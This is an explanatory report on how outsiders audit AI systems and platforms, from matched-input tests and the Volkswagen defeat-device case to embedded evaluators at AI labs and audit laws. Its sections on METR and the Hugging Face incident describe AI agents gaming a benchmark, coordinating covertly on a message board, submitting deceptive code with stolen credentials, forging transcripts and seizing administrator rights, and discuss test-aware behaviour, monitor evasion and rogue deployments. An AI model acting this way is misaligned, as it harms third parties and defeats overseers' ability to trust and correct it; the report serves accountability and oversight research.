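The auditing agents in these experiments could question an unchanging model as often as their budgets allowed. A journalist who wants to know whether the airline's agent treats passengers fairly has only a customer account. The airline can update the agent at any time, and it can close the account if it notices the test. Auditors in this position have developed several ways to collect evidence, mainly in studies of websites.

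### How outsiders collect evidence

Long before online platforms existed, researchers tested employers and landlords for discrimination by sending in applicants, or letters from invented applicants, who differed only in a feature such as race. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) adapted these "audit studies" to internet platforms. An auditor can read an operator's code if the operator publishes it. The paper also describes designs that need no help from the operator: asking users what they saw, collecting outputs automatically (scraping), setting up false accounts ("sock puppets"), and recruiting volunteers as testers.

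A matched-input test changes one feature of the input and keeps the rest the same. One example is Latanya Sweeney's 2013 study of the ads Google showed beside searches for people's names. Ads suggesting an arrest record were 25% more likely to appear for Black-sounding names than for white-sounding ones.

The journalist could test the airline's agent in a similar way. Suppose the journalist runs 400 pairs of chats, asking in the same words each time whether a four-hour delay entitles the passenger to compensation, and gives the passenger an English name in one chat and a Polish name in the other. In 340 pairs, both passengers get the same answer. In the other 60, the agent says yes only to the passenger with the English name 42 times, and only to the one with the Polish name 18 times. Language models often answer the same question differently on different occasions, so some pairs would probably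 differ even if the name had no effect. But those pairs should split about evenly between the names, and a split at least as uneven as 42 to 18 would happen by chance about 3 times in 1,000.

The result would be good evidence that the name affects the answer in chats like these. It wouldn't show whether the effect came from the training data, the customers' ratings or a sentence in the agent's instructions.

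Some systems respond to a user's history as well as to the latest message, so auditors give each test account a history. *You See It, They Don't* (2026) compared the Instagram comments shown to four accounts, one for each combination of gender (female or male) and party (Democrat or Republican). All four had the same date of birth, a meaningless user name and an empty profile, and their only activity was to follow politicians from one party. That was enough to fill each feed mostly with posts from that party. With only one account per combination, it is hard to tell the effect of gender or party from ordinary variation between accounts. Adding identical accounts would show how large that variation is.

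Auditors can now use language models to run such accounts in large numbers. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), a model runs each account as an invented American with a given age, race, education, home city and political outlook. This is a cheap way to get varied accounts, but the browsing only simulates what such a person would do.

Platforms also try to block false accounts. For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), researchers rented 100 residential internet connections to make their accounts look American. TikTok banned one account after the first day because its connection appeared to come from abroad.

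Data donated by users avoids some of these problems. Volunteers can install a browser extension that records what they see, or hand over their chat histories. The auditor then gets the outputs real people received, including any personalisation. But volunteers are rarely a representative sample, and their chats may contain other people's private information. The operator may also object. AlgorithmWatch ended a project of this kind on Instagram in 2021, after Facebook complained that it broke the platform's terms of use.

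### An audit of Google's AI Overviews

Auditors can collect outputs most easily when anyone can produce them by typing a query, as with Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above some search results. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), three researchers at Washington University in St. Louis ran 55,393 searches on trending topics over 40 days in March and April 2026. They saved each overview, the pages it cited and the ordinary first page of results.

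According to WashU (2026), the university's news site, overviews appeared for 13.7% of the searches, or about 7,600 times. The researchers divided these overviews into 98,020 checkable claims and compared each with the cited pages. About 11% of the claims had no support in those pages or contradicted them. An average overview therefore contained about 13 claims, one or two of which did not match its sources.

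The researchers also compared the cited sites with those on the first page of results. The cited sites had higher credibility scores on average, and 29.8% of them did not appear on the first page. An auditor who checked only the quality of the sources would have missed the mismatches.

These figures are strong evidence about how faithfully the overviews reported their sources on trending topics that spring. They are weaker evidence about accuracy, because a claim that its source doesn't support may still be true. They also don't measure the error rate an ordinary user would see, since people search for many things that aren't trending.

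The audit is much weaker evidence about why Google's system behaves as it does. Overviews appeared for 46.1% of searches about hobbies and leisure but only 7.5% of political ones, which the researchers take as a sign of undisclosed editorial choices. That is plausible, but nearly 65% of searches phrased as questions produced an overview, compared with 9.5% of the others. Part of the gap could therefore arise if people phrase fewer political searches as questions. An auditor could test this by searching for the same topics with and without question phrasing. If a gap remained, it would still be unclear whether someone at Google had written a rule about politics or the system had learned to avoid the subject.

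Nobody can repeat the audit exactly, because Google may have changed the system since April and outsiders can't get the old version. *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park et al., 2021) describes this as a general difficulty with studying platforms, whose content keeps changing and disappearing. Outside auditors should therefore save every output with its date and the account that received it.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

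Volkswagen's diesel cars show what an auditor can learn by measuring a system from outside, and what can be learned only from the code. To approve a model, regulators ran it on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed pattern of speeds and measured its exhaust. The Volkswagens passed, which proved that they could meet the limit on nitrogen oxides, at least when driven that way.

In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, fitted diesel cars with portable instruments and drove them on ordinary roads. Two Volkswagens emitted many times the legal limit. The measurements refuted the claim that these cars met the limit in normal driving, but they didn't establish the cause. Hills, hard acceleration and faulty parts can all raise emissions, and Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions. It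 admitted in September 2015 that its software was responsible, after US regulators ran more tests and refused to approve its next diesel models.

If a manufacturer doesn't admit to cheating, road tests can leave the question open for a long time. According to a University of Michigan article, the British, French and German governments later tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. About 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the limit. The manufacturers did not deny that software was reducing the emission controls, but argued that legal exemptions allowed it.

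In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues (2017) examined the software in the engine's control unit. The code compared the distance the car had covered since starting with the distance expected at that point in an official test. If the two stopped matching, the car could switch to a mode with weaker emission controls. In a talk transcribed on Amara, co-author Felix Domke said this was labelled an "acoustic function" in the code. He confirmed that it worked by driving a Volkswagen Sharan through the test's pattern of speeds and logging the data.

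Only the code could prove that the software was checking for the test itself. An auditor can gather some evidence of this from outside by repeating the official test and changing one condition at a time, much like a matched-input test. The ICCT's *VW defeat devices* outlines a seven-step method of this kind for auditors who can't interpret the engine's software. But driving a car can't reveal every condition that its software checks, or whether untested cars contain the same function. Contag and colleagues could search the software for it automatically, and CarNewsCafe's *International Team Reveals Mechanisms of VW, Fiat Software Emissions Defeat Codes* reports that they found a potential defeat device in more than 400 of some 900 versions, covering eight years.

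They were "potential" devices partly because the code was not always active. Bosch supplied the control units, and carmakers turned the function on by entering particular settings, according to UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests*. A reviewer therefore needed the settings as well as the code to tell whether the function was active. Purpose can also be hard to prove from code alone. The Fiat 500X's software had a timer that reduced emission controls 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started. Many official tests last about that long, but the code does not show why the timer was set that way.

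US law requires manufacturers to give the regulator a list of every device that alters emission controls, with a justification for each (ICCT, 2016), so a reviewer who finds an unlisted device doesn't have to prove what it was for. Regulators could ask for a similar list of the conditions under which an AI agent's scaffold switches models, filters or instructions.

The comparison with Volkswagen works well for the parts of an agent that people write. If the airline's scaffold sent suspected auditors to a more careful model, its code would contain that condition, and a reviewer could read it as Domke read the engine software. But a model that has learned to behave better in tests contains no such line of code. In Santos-Grueiro's small Llama model, that policy was spread through the same weights as everything else the model had learned. Researchers can look for internal signs that a model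 recognises a test and suppress them, as Anthropic has done. If the model's behaviour doesn't change, however, they may have suppressed the wrong signs.

Volkswagen's rule was also written by people who knew what it did, whereas a model could learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it. Even a perfect explanation of the weights would not show what the developer knew, so an auditor would need training records and interviews with staff to find out.

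### Researchers' rights under the Digital Services Act

An online platform can do much more to keep outsiders away from its data than Volkswagen could do to stop researchers from buying and driving its cars. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, notes that X ended free access for academic researchers to its API (an interface through which programs request data) in 2023, and that Meta closed its monitoring tool CrowdTangle in 2024. Auditors who scrape data or use false accounts also risk being sued, because these methods often break a platform's terms of use. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants regulators to have the power to penalise platforms that actively disrupt independent audits.

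The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to some of the data held by platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must also pay for independent audits. Article 40 provides two routes to the data.

| | Article 40(12) | Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | What is publicly accessible on the service | Internal data |
| Who decides on a request | The platform | A national regulator |
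| Main conditions | Research on systemic risks, no commercial interest, data protection | The same, plus a post at a research institution and free publication of the results |
| Available since | 2023 | October 2025 |

Internal data could answer questions that outside audits can't. In the first week of Article 40(4), AlgorithmWatch used it to request data on how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many only read the AI Overview, which test searches can't reveal. But *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported in May that researchers had filed almost 50 requests and had not yet obtained any data.

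Article 40(12) covers only what users can already see, but X granted just 4.7% of requests under it, according to Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*. On 5 December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision that a platform had broken the act. Two of the three breaches concerned X's paid blue checkmarks and its archive of advertisements. The third, which accounted for €40 million of the fine, was its failure to give researchers public data. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, list four faults behind this failure: X defined eligible researchers too narrowly, handled their applications badly, restricted how much data they could get and for how long, and banned independent collection in its contracts.

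The Commission's reasoning is useful to auditors of other platforms too. The Commission considers a wait of more than two months an undue delay and allows eligible researchers to scrape public data without asking the platform first, as the German news site Netzpolitik explains in *Digital Services Act*. Marsh and Seiling (2026) point out in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* that anyone could buy equivalent access for $5,000 a month, so X could hardly argue that the data was too sensitive to share.

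X appealed to the EU's General Court in February 2026. *Musk's X Challenges EU Fine in First DSA Court Appeal* (Newsmax, 2026) describes the appeal as the first court challenge to a fine under the Digital Services Act. The US government applied in September to support X's case (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). If X wins, the ruling could narrow researchers' rights against every large platform.

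Researchers can also go to national courts. In February 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to let Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit organisation, collect public data ahead of the Hungarian elections without the usual limits. Alvarado Rincón and colleagues say the ruling confirms that researchers can sue where they are based. They have to sue quickly. The organisation lost an earlier case over the German elections because the court thought it had waited too long.

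### Will researchers get all the data?

In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan for correcting its breaches. X promised free and faster data access, and terms of use that no longer forbid eligible researchers from scraping. It has until mid-January 2027 to make the changes, which an outside auditor will then assess. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, partly because of its audit measures. *X's Data Access Remedies* (Samuel, 2026) argues that researchers will have to find out whether X has changed by applying for access and recording what happens.

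Even if X approves every application, the data may be incomplete. Bekavac and Palmieri showed this with Meta and TikTok, whose research tools are the most mature. They used test accounts to record everything that Instagram and TikTok sent to users' devices around the 2024 US and 2025 German elections, then requested the same posts through the official tools. Meta's tool left out 49.35% of the Instagram posts because the accounts behind them had too few followers. Between 17.7% and 23.3% of the TikTok posts became unavailable within weeks, and the rate was about twice as high for political posts.

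The tools also left out much of the information attached to each post. TikTok's tool provided 32 of the 186 data fields that its website sends to a browser. The missing fields included some of the most useful to an auditor, the labels showing that a platform had moderated a post or reduced its reach. Researchers who relied on the official data would not have known how much was missing, so Bekavac and Palmieri want X's auditor to make the same comparison. An auditor who only confirmed that X had an application form and charged no fee could pass a service that withheld half of the relevant posts.

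These rights will soon apply to ChatGPT, which the Commission designated as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026. OpenAI's new duties begin in January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect researchers to gain access to whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. It is unclear how much that will be, because ChatGPT writes each answer for one user, whereas many people can see the same post on X. It is also unclear whether the designation covers ordinary chats or only web searches. Auditors will probably still need test accounts and donated chats to find out what ChatGPT tells its users.

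## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

Auditors cannot use test accounts or donated chats to study models that a company uses internally and never releases. In 2026, several AI companies let outsiders examine some of these models. The outsiders saw records that the public could not have obtained, but they needed the companies' permission, and the companies set most of the terms.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

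The broadest assessment so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR is a non-profit that studies how capable and dangerous AI agents are. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, which customers usually see only in summary. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was.

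METR assessed whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission. It looked at means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards). It concluded that between 16 February and 16 March the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against security and monitoring.

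METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months. In July, OpenAI's agents organised a break-in at another company over several days, which fits that forecast. But OpenAI had launched those agents itself for an experiment, so they were arguably not a rogue deployment in METR's sense.

The rules on publication gave METR more freedom than it usually gets. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public information could appear in the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, but METR did not need their approval. But when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top of the summary.

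METR acknowledges the compromises it made. A company could leave at any point before it approved the use of its information, and METR would not reveal that it had taken part, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and withdrew. Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only where it thought the redaction mattered a lot to its conclusions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

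These choices make the report much more useful for judging the industry than for judging any one company. A regulator would learn little from it about whether Meta, for example, was following its own safety policy. METR says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

### Reviewing the developer's argument

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, examining the company's arguments that a risk from its own models is low. METR lists five such reviews between October 2025 and November 2026. The last two cover separate sections of Anthropic's August 2026 report, one on misalignment in high-stakes settings and the other on the risks of automating AI research.

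Take Anthropic's argument that Mythos Preview would struggle to plan anything complicated without leaving a trace in its chain of thought. For this to make sabotage unlikely, at least four things have to be true:

1. Serious sabotage would take many steps of planning.
2. The model has to write those steps down.
3. Training has not taught it to disguise them.
4. Somebody, or some monitoring software, would notice them.

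A reviewer can check these one at a time, asking, for example, whether the second holds for a hacking task that lasts all day. The accidental grading of the model's reasoning makes the third more doubtful. If any of the four fails, the conclusion no longer follows, even if every test result in the risk report is accurate.

With this method, the evaluator can see which tests are worth running, and the developer has to state claims that somebody can check. The main weakness is that the developer chooses the claims. If nobody at the company has thought of a risk, it will be missing from the argument, and a reviewer who only follows the argument may not think of it either. Evaluators can partly make up for this by attacking the safeguards. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had found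 several new vulnerabilities.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. An estimated 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into that way. Many agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some found a place where they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents used it, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly, it seems, to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked. According to The Decoder, OpenAI took at least a week after the first signs of trouble to realise that its own models were responsible.

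OpenAI then let in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their methods and findings. They had agreed on a two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back twice, so they spent six days on its premises in total. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

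On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. They noted the gaps this left, and for the third visit OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts of agents that had used the message board. These corrected some mistakes, including one about who had organised the cheating. The investigators had thought "PHASEONE", a word that recurred in the messages, was a stage of a joint project, but it was the name of an agent that had been assigning work to hundreds of others.

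To check how complete the new set was, the investigators also picked 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. Other auditors could use the same check whenever a company selects the records they see, as long as they can get a second set of records for comparison.

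#### Using AI agents to read the evidence

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files. This was too much to read in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked what they could by hand but say they often had to defer to the agents' analysis.

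The investigators found several errors in the agents' work. One agent missed a large amount of data when it drew a chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description. The agent analysing the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second agent review the case, it suggested that the first analysis might have been too harsh, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

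GPT-5.6 Sol was also a problematic choice for the analysis because about 5% of the agents in the attack were instances of the same model. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis, but they say they might have missed some. An auditor in this position could have a different company's model analyse a sample of the same transcripts. Agreement between the two analyses would make it less likely that loyalty to other copies of itself had skewed GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis, though both models could still have made the same mistakes.

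The records were not fully reliable either. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had found the answer, so they looked for ways to falsify the transcripts. In about 7% of them, agents had replaced the real result of a command with a fake one. The investigators found only small, obvious experiments, but they could not rule out better forgeries. OpenAI also did not copy the message board until 20 July, by which time agents had gained administrator rights over the computers that ran it. The investigators think it unlikely that agents altered the board, but could not rule it out.

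#### The questions left open

METR had published a proposal for investigations of this kind in July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. It sets out the questions an outside investigation should answer, the access investigators might need and how they should share the results. Six of the seven questions in the agreement closely resemble questions in the proposal. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the nature of the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour. It is fairly clear from each of the seven questions what evidence is needed to answer it. The agreement leaves out three other topics from the proposal.

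| Question | In the agreement with OpenAI? | Evidence it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part, with what instructions, and what did they do? | Yes | Prompts, transcripts and messages |
| How did the agents reason, cooperate and conceal their actions? | Yes | Raw chains of thought |
| Was this part of a broader pattern? | No | Records from other dates and other training runs |
| Would the agents have done something worse in other circumstances? | No | The model itself, to run in altered scenarios |
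| How did the behaviour arise in training, and what would correct it? | No | Checkpoints, training data and rewards |

Outside evaluators could not have properly answered the question about worse behaviour anyway. About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent". OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and said that even its own researchers could not query it. Nobody outside OpenAI can therefore replay the attack under altered conditions, the way UK AISI replayed Mythos 5's attack.

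Of the missing questions, the one about a broader pattern probably matters most to a regulator. The investigators could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all their material was from 7 July or later. OpenAI said in a conference talk that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. California sued the company in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. An outside investigation covering all these events could have tested that allegation.

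The agreement also didn't cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage or the adequacy of the company's planned repairs. The investigation is good evidence of what the agents did and why, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI has fixed the problem.

### The agreements of autumn 2026

The incident increased the pressure on companies to let outsiders in for longer. In September, Anthropic promised to host evaluators with access like that of its employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on the 12th. Faculty, a British AI company owned by the consultancy Accenture, leads Anthropic's evaluators.

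On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is a voluntary agreement, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
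2. An internal team checks that these controls work and gets any problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from both and sees that the company acts on them.

The accord does not appoint an auditor or specify a testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and work out standards themselves. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and help write the standard that the auditor applies.

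OpenAI was the first to publish detailed terms. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations. The details below come from announcements by OpenAI and the assessors, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in the newsletter thezvi.

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer's intentions, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
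| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests after training are good enough and cover enough | Six weeks; no publication of results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings made public |

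In October METR proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, but the agreed scope is narrower, as OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote. Within the chosen training run, METR can see checkpoints, saved episodes and monitoring records, and can decide for itself what to look for. That is more than it had in the Hugging Face investigation, where it could not examine how the models were trained.

### What Apollo will assess

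Apollo's assignment puts part of its proposal for training-run assessments into practice. Apollo uses "subversion" to mean a model's covert efforts to work against what its developer intends. It will assess four claims.

| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Training did not give models an incentive for subversion | Training data, and records of what OpenAI changed during training |
| Strong tests and determined attempts to provoke it do not bring out subversion | Apollo's own tests of models and checkpoints, and OpenAI's results |
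| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | Monitoring records and behaviour that the monitors flagged |
| The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Chains of thought, and tests of the monitoring systems |

These are real compliance claims, and a single clear counterexample would refute any of the first three. The fourth is harder to test. If the second and third claims are true, there may be no genuine examples of subversive reasoning to test the monitors on. Apollo would then have to use planted examples, which may be easier to detect than genuine ones.

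Apollo has access only to the models, periods and questions it has agreed on with OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). OpenAI can withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

How much this matters depends less on the amount OpenAI withholds than on how it chooses what to withhold. Suppose models attempted subversion in ten of a million internal sessions, and Apollo would recognise every attempt it saw. If OpenAI withheld a tenth of the sessions at random, the chance of Apollo missing all ten attempts would be 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. But if all ten happened in one secret project, and OpenAI withheld that project to protect its intellectual property, Apollo would see none of them. The third claim would then look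 true, even though nobody had acted in bad faith. Apollo should therefore report how many records were withheld and what kinds of work they came from.

Apollo can interview only employees OpenAI has approved. If another employee approaches an assessor, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. It also can't publish a fact it learns in conversation unless it can establish it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

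There is a reasonable case for requiring attestations, since an employee may misremember something or know only part of the story, and a formal statement makes the company answerable if it is false. But the requirement works badly when an employee's account contradicts the company's official one, which is when an interview is most valuable.

OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact confidential information from its reports, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not do so simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. Even so, readers could be left with a conclusion they have very little means of checking.

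### The dispute over independence

Before OpenAI published these terms, more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations set out their own conditions in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (18 September 2026). They ask that evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. They also ask that an AI company not own or govern its evaluators, have other significant business with them, or pay them in a way that depends on what they find.

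#### Choice of staff and access

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams and chooses which employees they can talk to. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms for Apollo support the claim about access to employees. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

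OpenAI replies that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. It also says it is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. That seems true, but Altman had promised the same access an employee has, and an employee can usually talk to a colleague without asking the company first.

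Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently dismissed make a stronger criticism. They had been closely involved with the Hugging Face investigation and, according to thezvi, they think the new structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants. OpenAI said it dismissed them for improperly sharing information during outside work on safety. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, employees who know about them may be careful about what they tell an assessor.

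#### Money and other business

METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, but it used about $400,000 worth of free OpenAI model credits for the analysis. This seems a small threat to its independence, since the credits were used for the work itself and METR had raised commitments of about $71 million from other sources in the previous six months. METR depends on the companies much more for access than for money. Unlike a regulator with statutory powers, it can return only if they invite it. The investigators write that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

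Other evaluators have closer commercial ties. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work for OpenAI. That seems fair, since the findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and the work shouldn't be counted as an audit. Accenture has partnered with Anthropic since December 2025 to bring Claude to business customers, so the letter's condition about other significant business would seem to exclude Faculty. The partnership doesn't show that Faculty will be lenient, but readers of its findings should know about it.

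#### Control of publication

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the public report on the Hugging Face incident. The investigators' private report to the company contained more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to quote thirty in the public report, and they paraphrased some of the others. In exchange, they could state at the top whether any redaction that mattered to their conclusions had gone unexplained, and they said that none had. This is useful because readers can't see the redacted passages and the investigators could. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that, in a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring but could publish only a broad summary and could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

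The companies have good reasons for some of this control. They worry that evaluators will pass secrets to rivals. Publishing a vulnerability before it is fixed could also help an attacker. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix what assessors find before the assessors publish it, which is normal practice in computer security.

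These reasons justify delays and redacting technical details. They also partly justify limiting interviews, since an employee can easily reveal a secret in conversation. But a company could deal with that risk by restricting where evaluators work afterwards, and OpenAI's protocols already include cooling-off periods. It is less clear why protecting secrets would require the company to choose whom evaluators interview.

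#### The claims that nobody is checking

Researchers at the governance institute GovAI and elsewhere published *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* in September. The paper recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for escalating serious concerns. It recommends that the assessments cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and the models' alignment.

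OpenAI's first four agreements deal mainly with alignment and how to detect it. None deals mainly with permissions and security controls, although the agents in July could communicate only because of a gap in these. Mowshowitz points out that there is also no assessor responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The closest is a follow-up that Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out in early 2027 on how test results affect the decision to release a model.

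## What the law asks auditors to verify

OpenAI invited the evaluators who now work inside the company. A law can give auditors access that a company would rather refuse, and it can specify which claims they must check. Laws differ widely in the evidence they require. New York City requires statistics about the applicants a hiring tool selects. The EU's AI Act starts with documents and lets national authorities read source code only if other checks are not enough. US bank regulators have long wanted to know whether a model's design makes sense.

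### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that substantially assists employers in deciding whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The city has enforced these rules since July 2023.

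The audit consists mainly of impact ratios. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most successful group. Suppose the airline uses a tool to screen applicants for cabin crew jobs, and the tool passes 200 of 400 men and 120 of 300 women:

- selection rate for men = 200/400 = 0.50
- selection rate for women = 120/300 = 0.40
- impact ratio for women = 0.40/0.50 = 0.80

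The auditor does the same for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations of sex and race or ethnicity. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of possible discrimination, so this tool is right at that threshold. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the airline could publish a ratio of 0.30 and still comply, though it might face a claim under other laws.

An auditor needs only the selection records to calculate these ratios, which makes the audit cheap and easy to repeat. Relying on these records also suits the task, since Goyal and colleagues found that access to a model's internals added little when auditors estimated a fairness gap. But a good ratio does not show that the tool measures anything relevant to the job, since a tool that picked applicants at random would have a ratio of about 1.

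The city's rules also allow auditors to pool data from several employers. Suppose the tool passes 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women who apply to a hotel chain, a ratio of 0.60. Among applicants to the other employers in the pool, it passes 950 of 1,900 men and 912 of 1,900 women. The published ratio is then 0.94, and the hotel chain can rely on it as long as the audit included the chain's data.

If a tool scores people instead of passing or rejecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If half the men and half the women do, the ratio of the two shares is 1. If an employer then interviews only the top 5% of scorers, and all of them are men, the audit will not show it.

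In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) studied compliance by having 155 student investigators look through the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices about the use of a tool. The other employers may not all have broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software "substantially" assists a decision, and those who conclude that it doesn't have nothing to publish. An employer with embarrassing ratios has a reason to decide that its tool is exempt. Outsiders can't distinguish an employer that has no tool covered by the law from one that has such a tool and hides it.

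The New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. So few complaints is to be expected, because applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know exists. To find the missing audits, an inspector would need to go into a company and see what software its recruiters use.

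### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act also covers hiring tools, which it classes as high-risk, along with many systems used in education, credit and policing. Before providers put a high-risk system on the market, they must show in a "conformity assessment" that they have met requirements on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight and accuracy.

For most of these systems, including hiring tools, the provider carries out the assessment itself. Under Article 43, an outside assessor, called a notified body, mainly examines biometric systems such as face recognition, and a biometrics provider that has fully applied the official technical standards can choose to do without one. AI in regulated products such as medical devices goes through the existing procedures for those products. (This is how the 2024 text divides the work. A 2026 amendment, the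 Digital Omnibus, has since changed parts of the article.)

Annex VII sets out what a notified body does:

1. It reviews the provider's quality management system, meaning the procedures for designing, developing and testing the product.
2. It examines the technical documentation. Where relevant, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data.
3. It can demand more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must run its own.
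4. If every other reasonable way of checking has proved insufficient, it can ask for access to the trained model, including its parameters.
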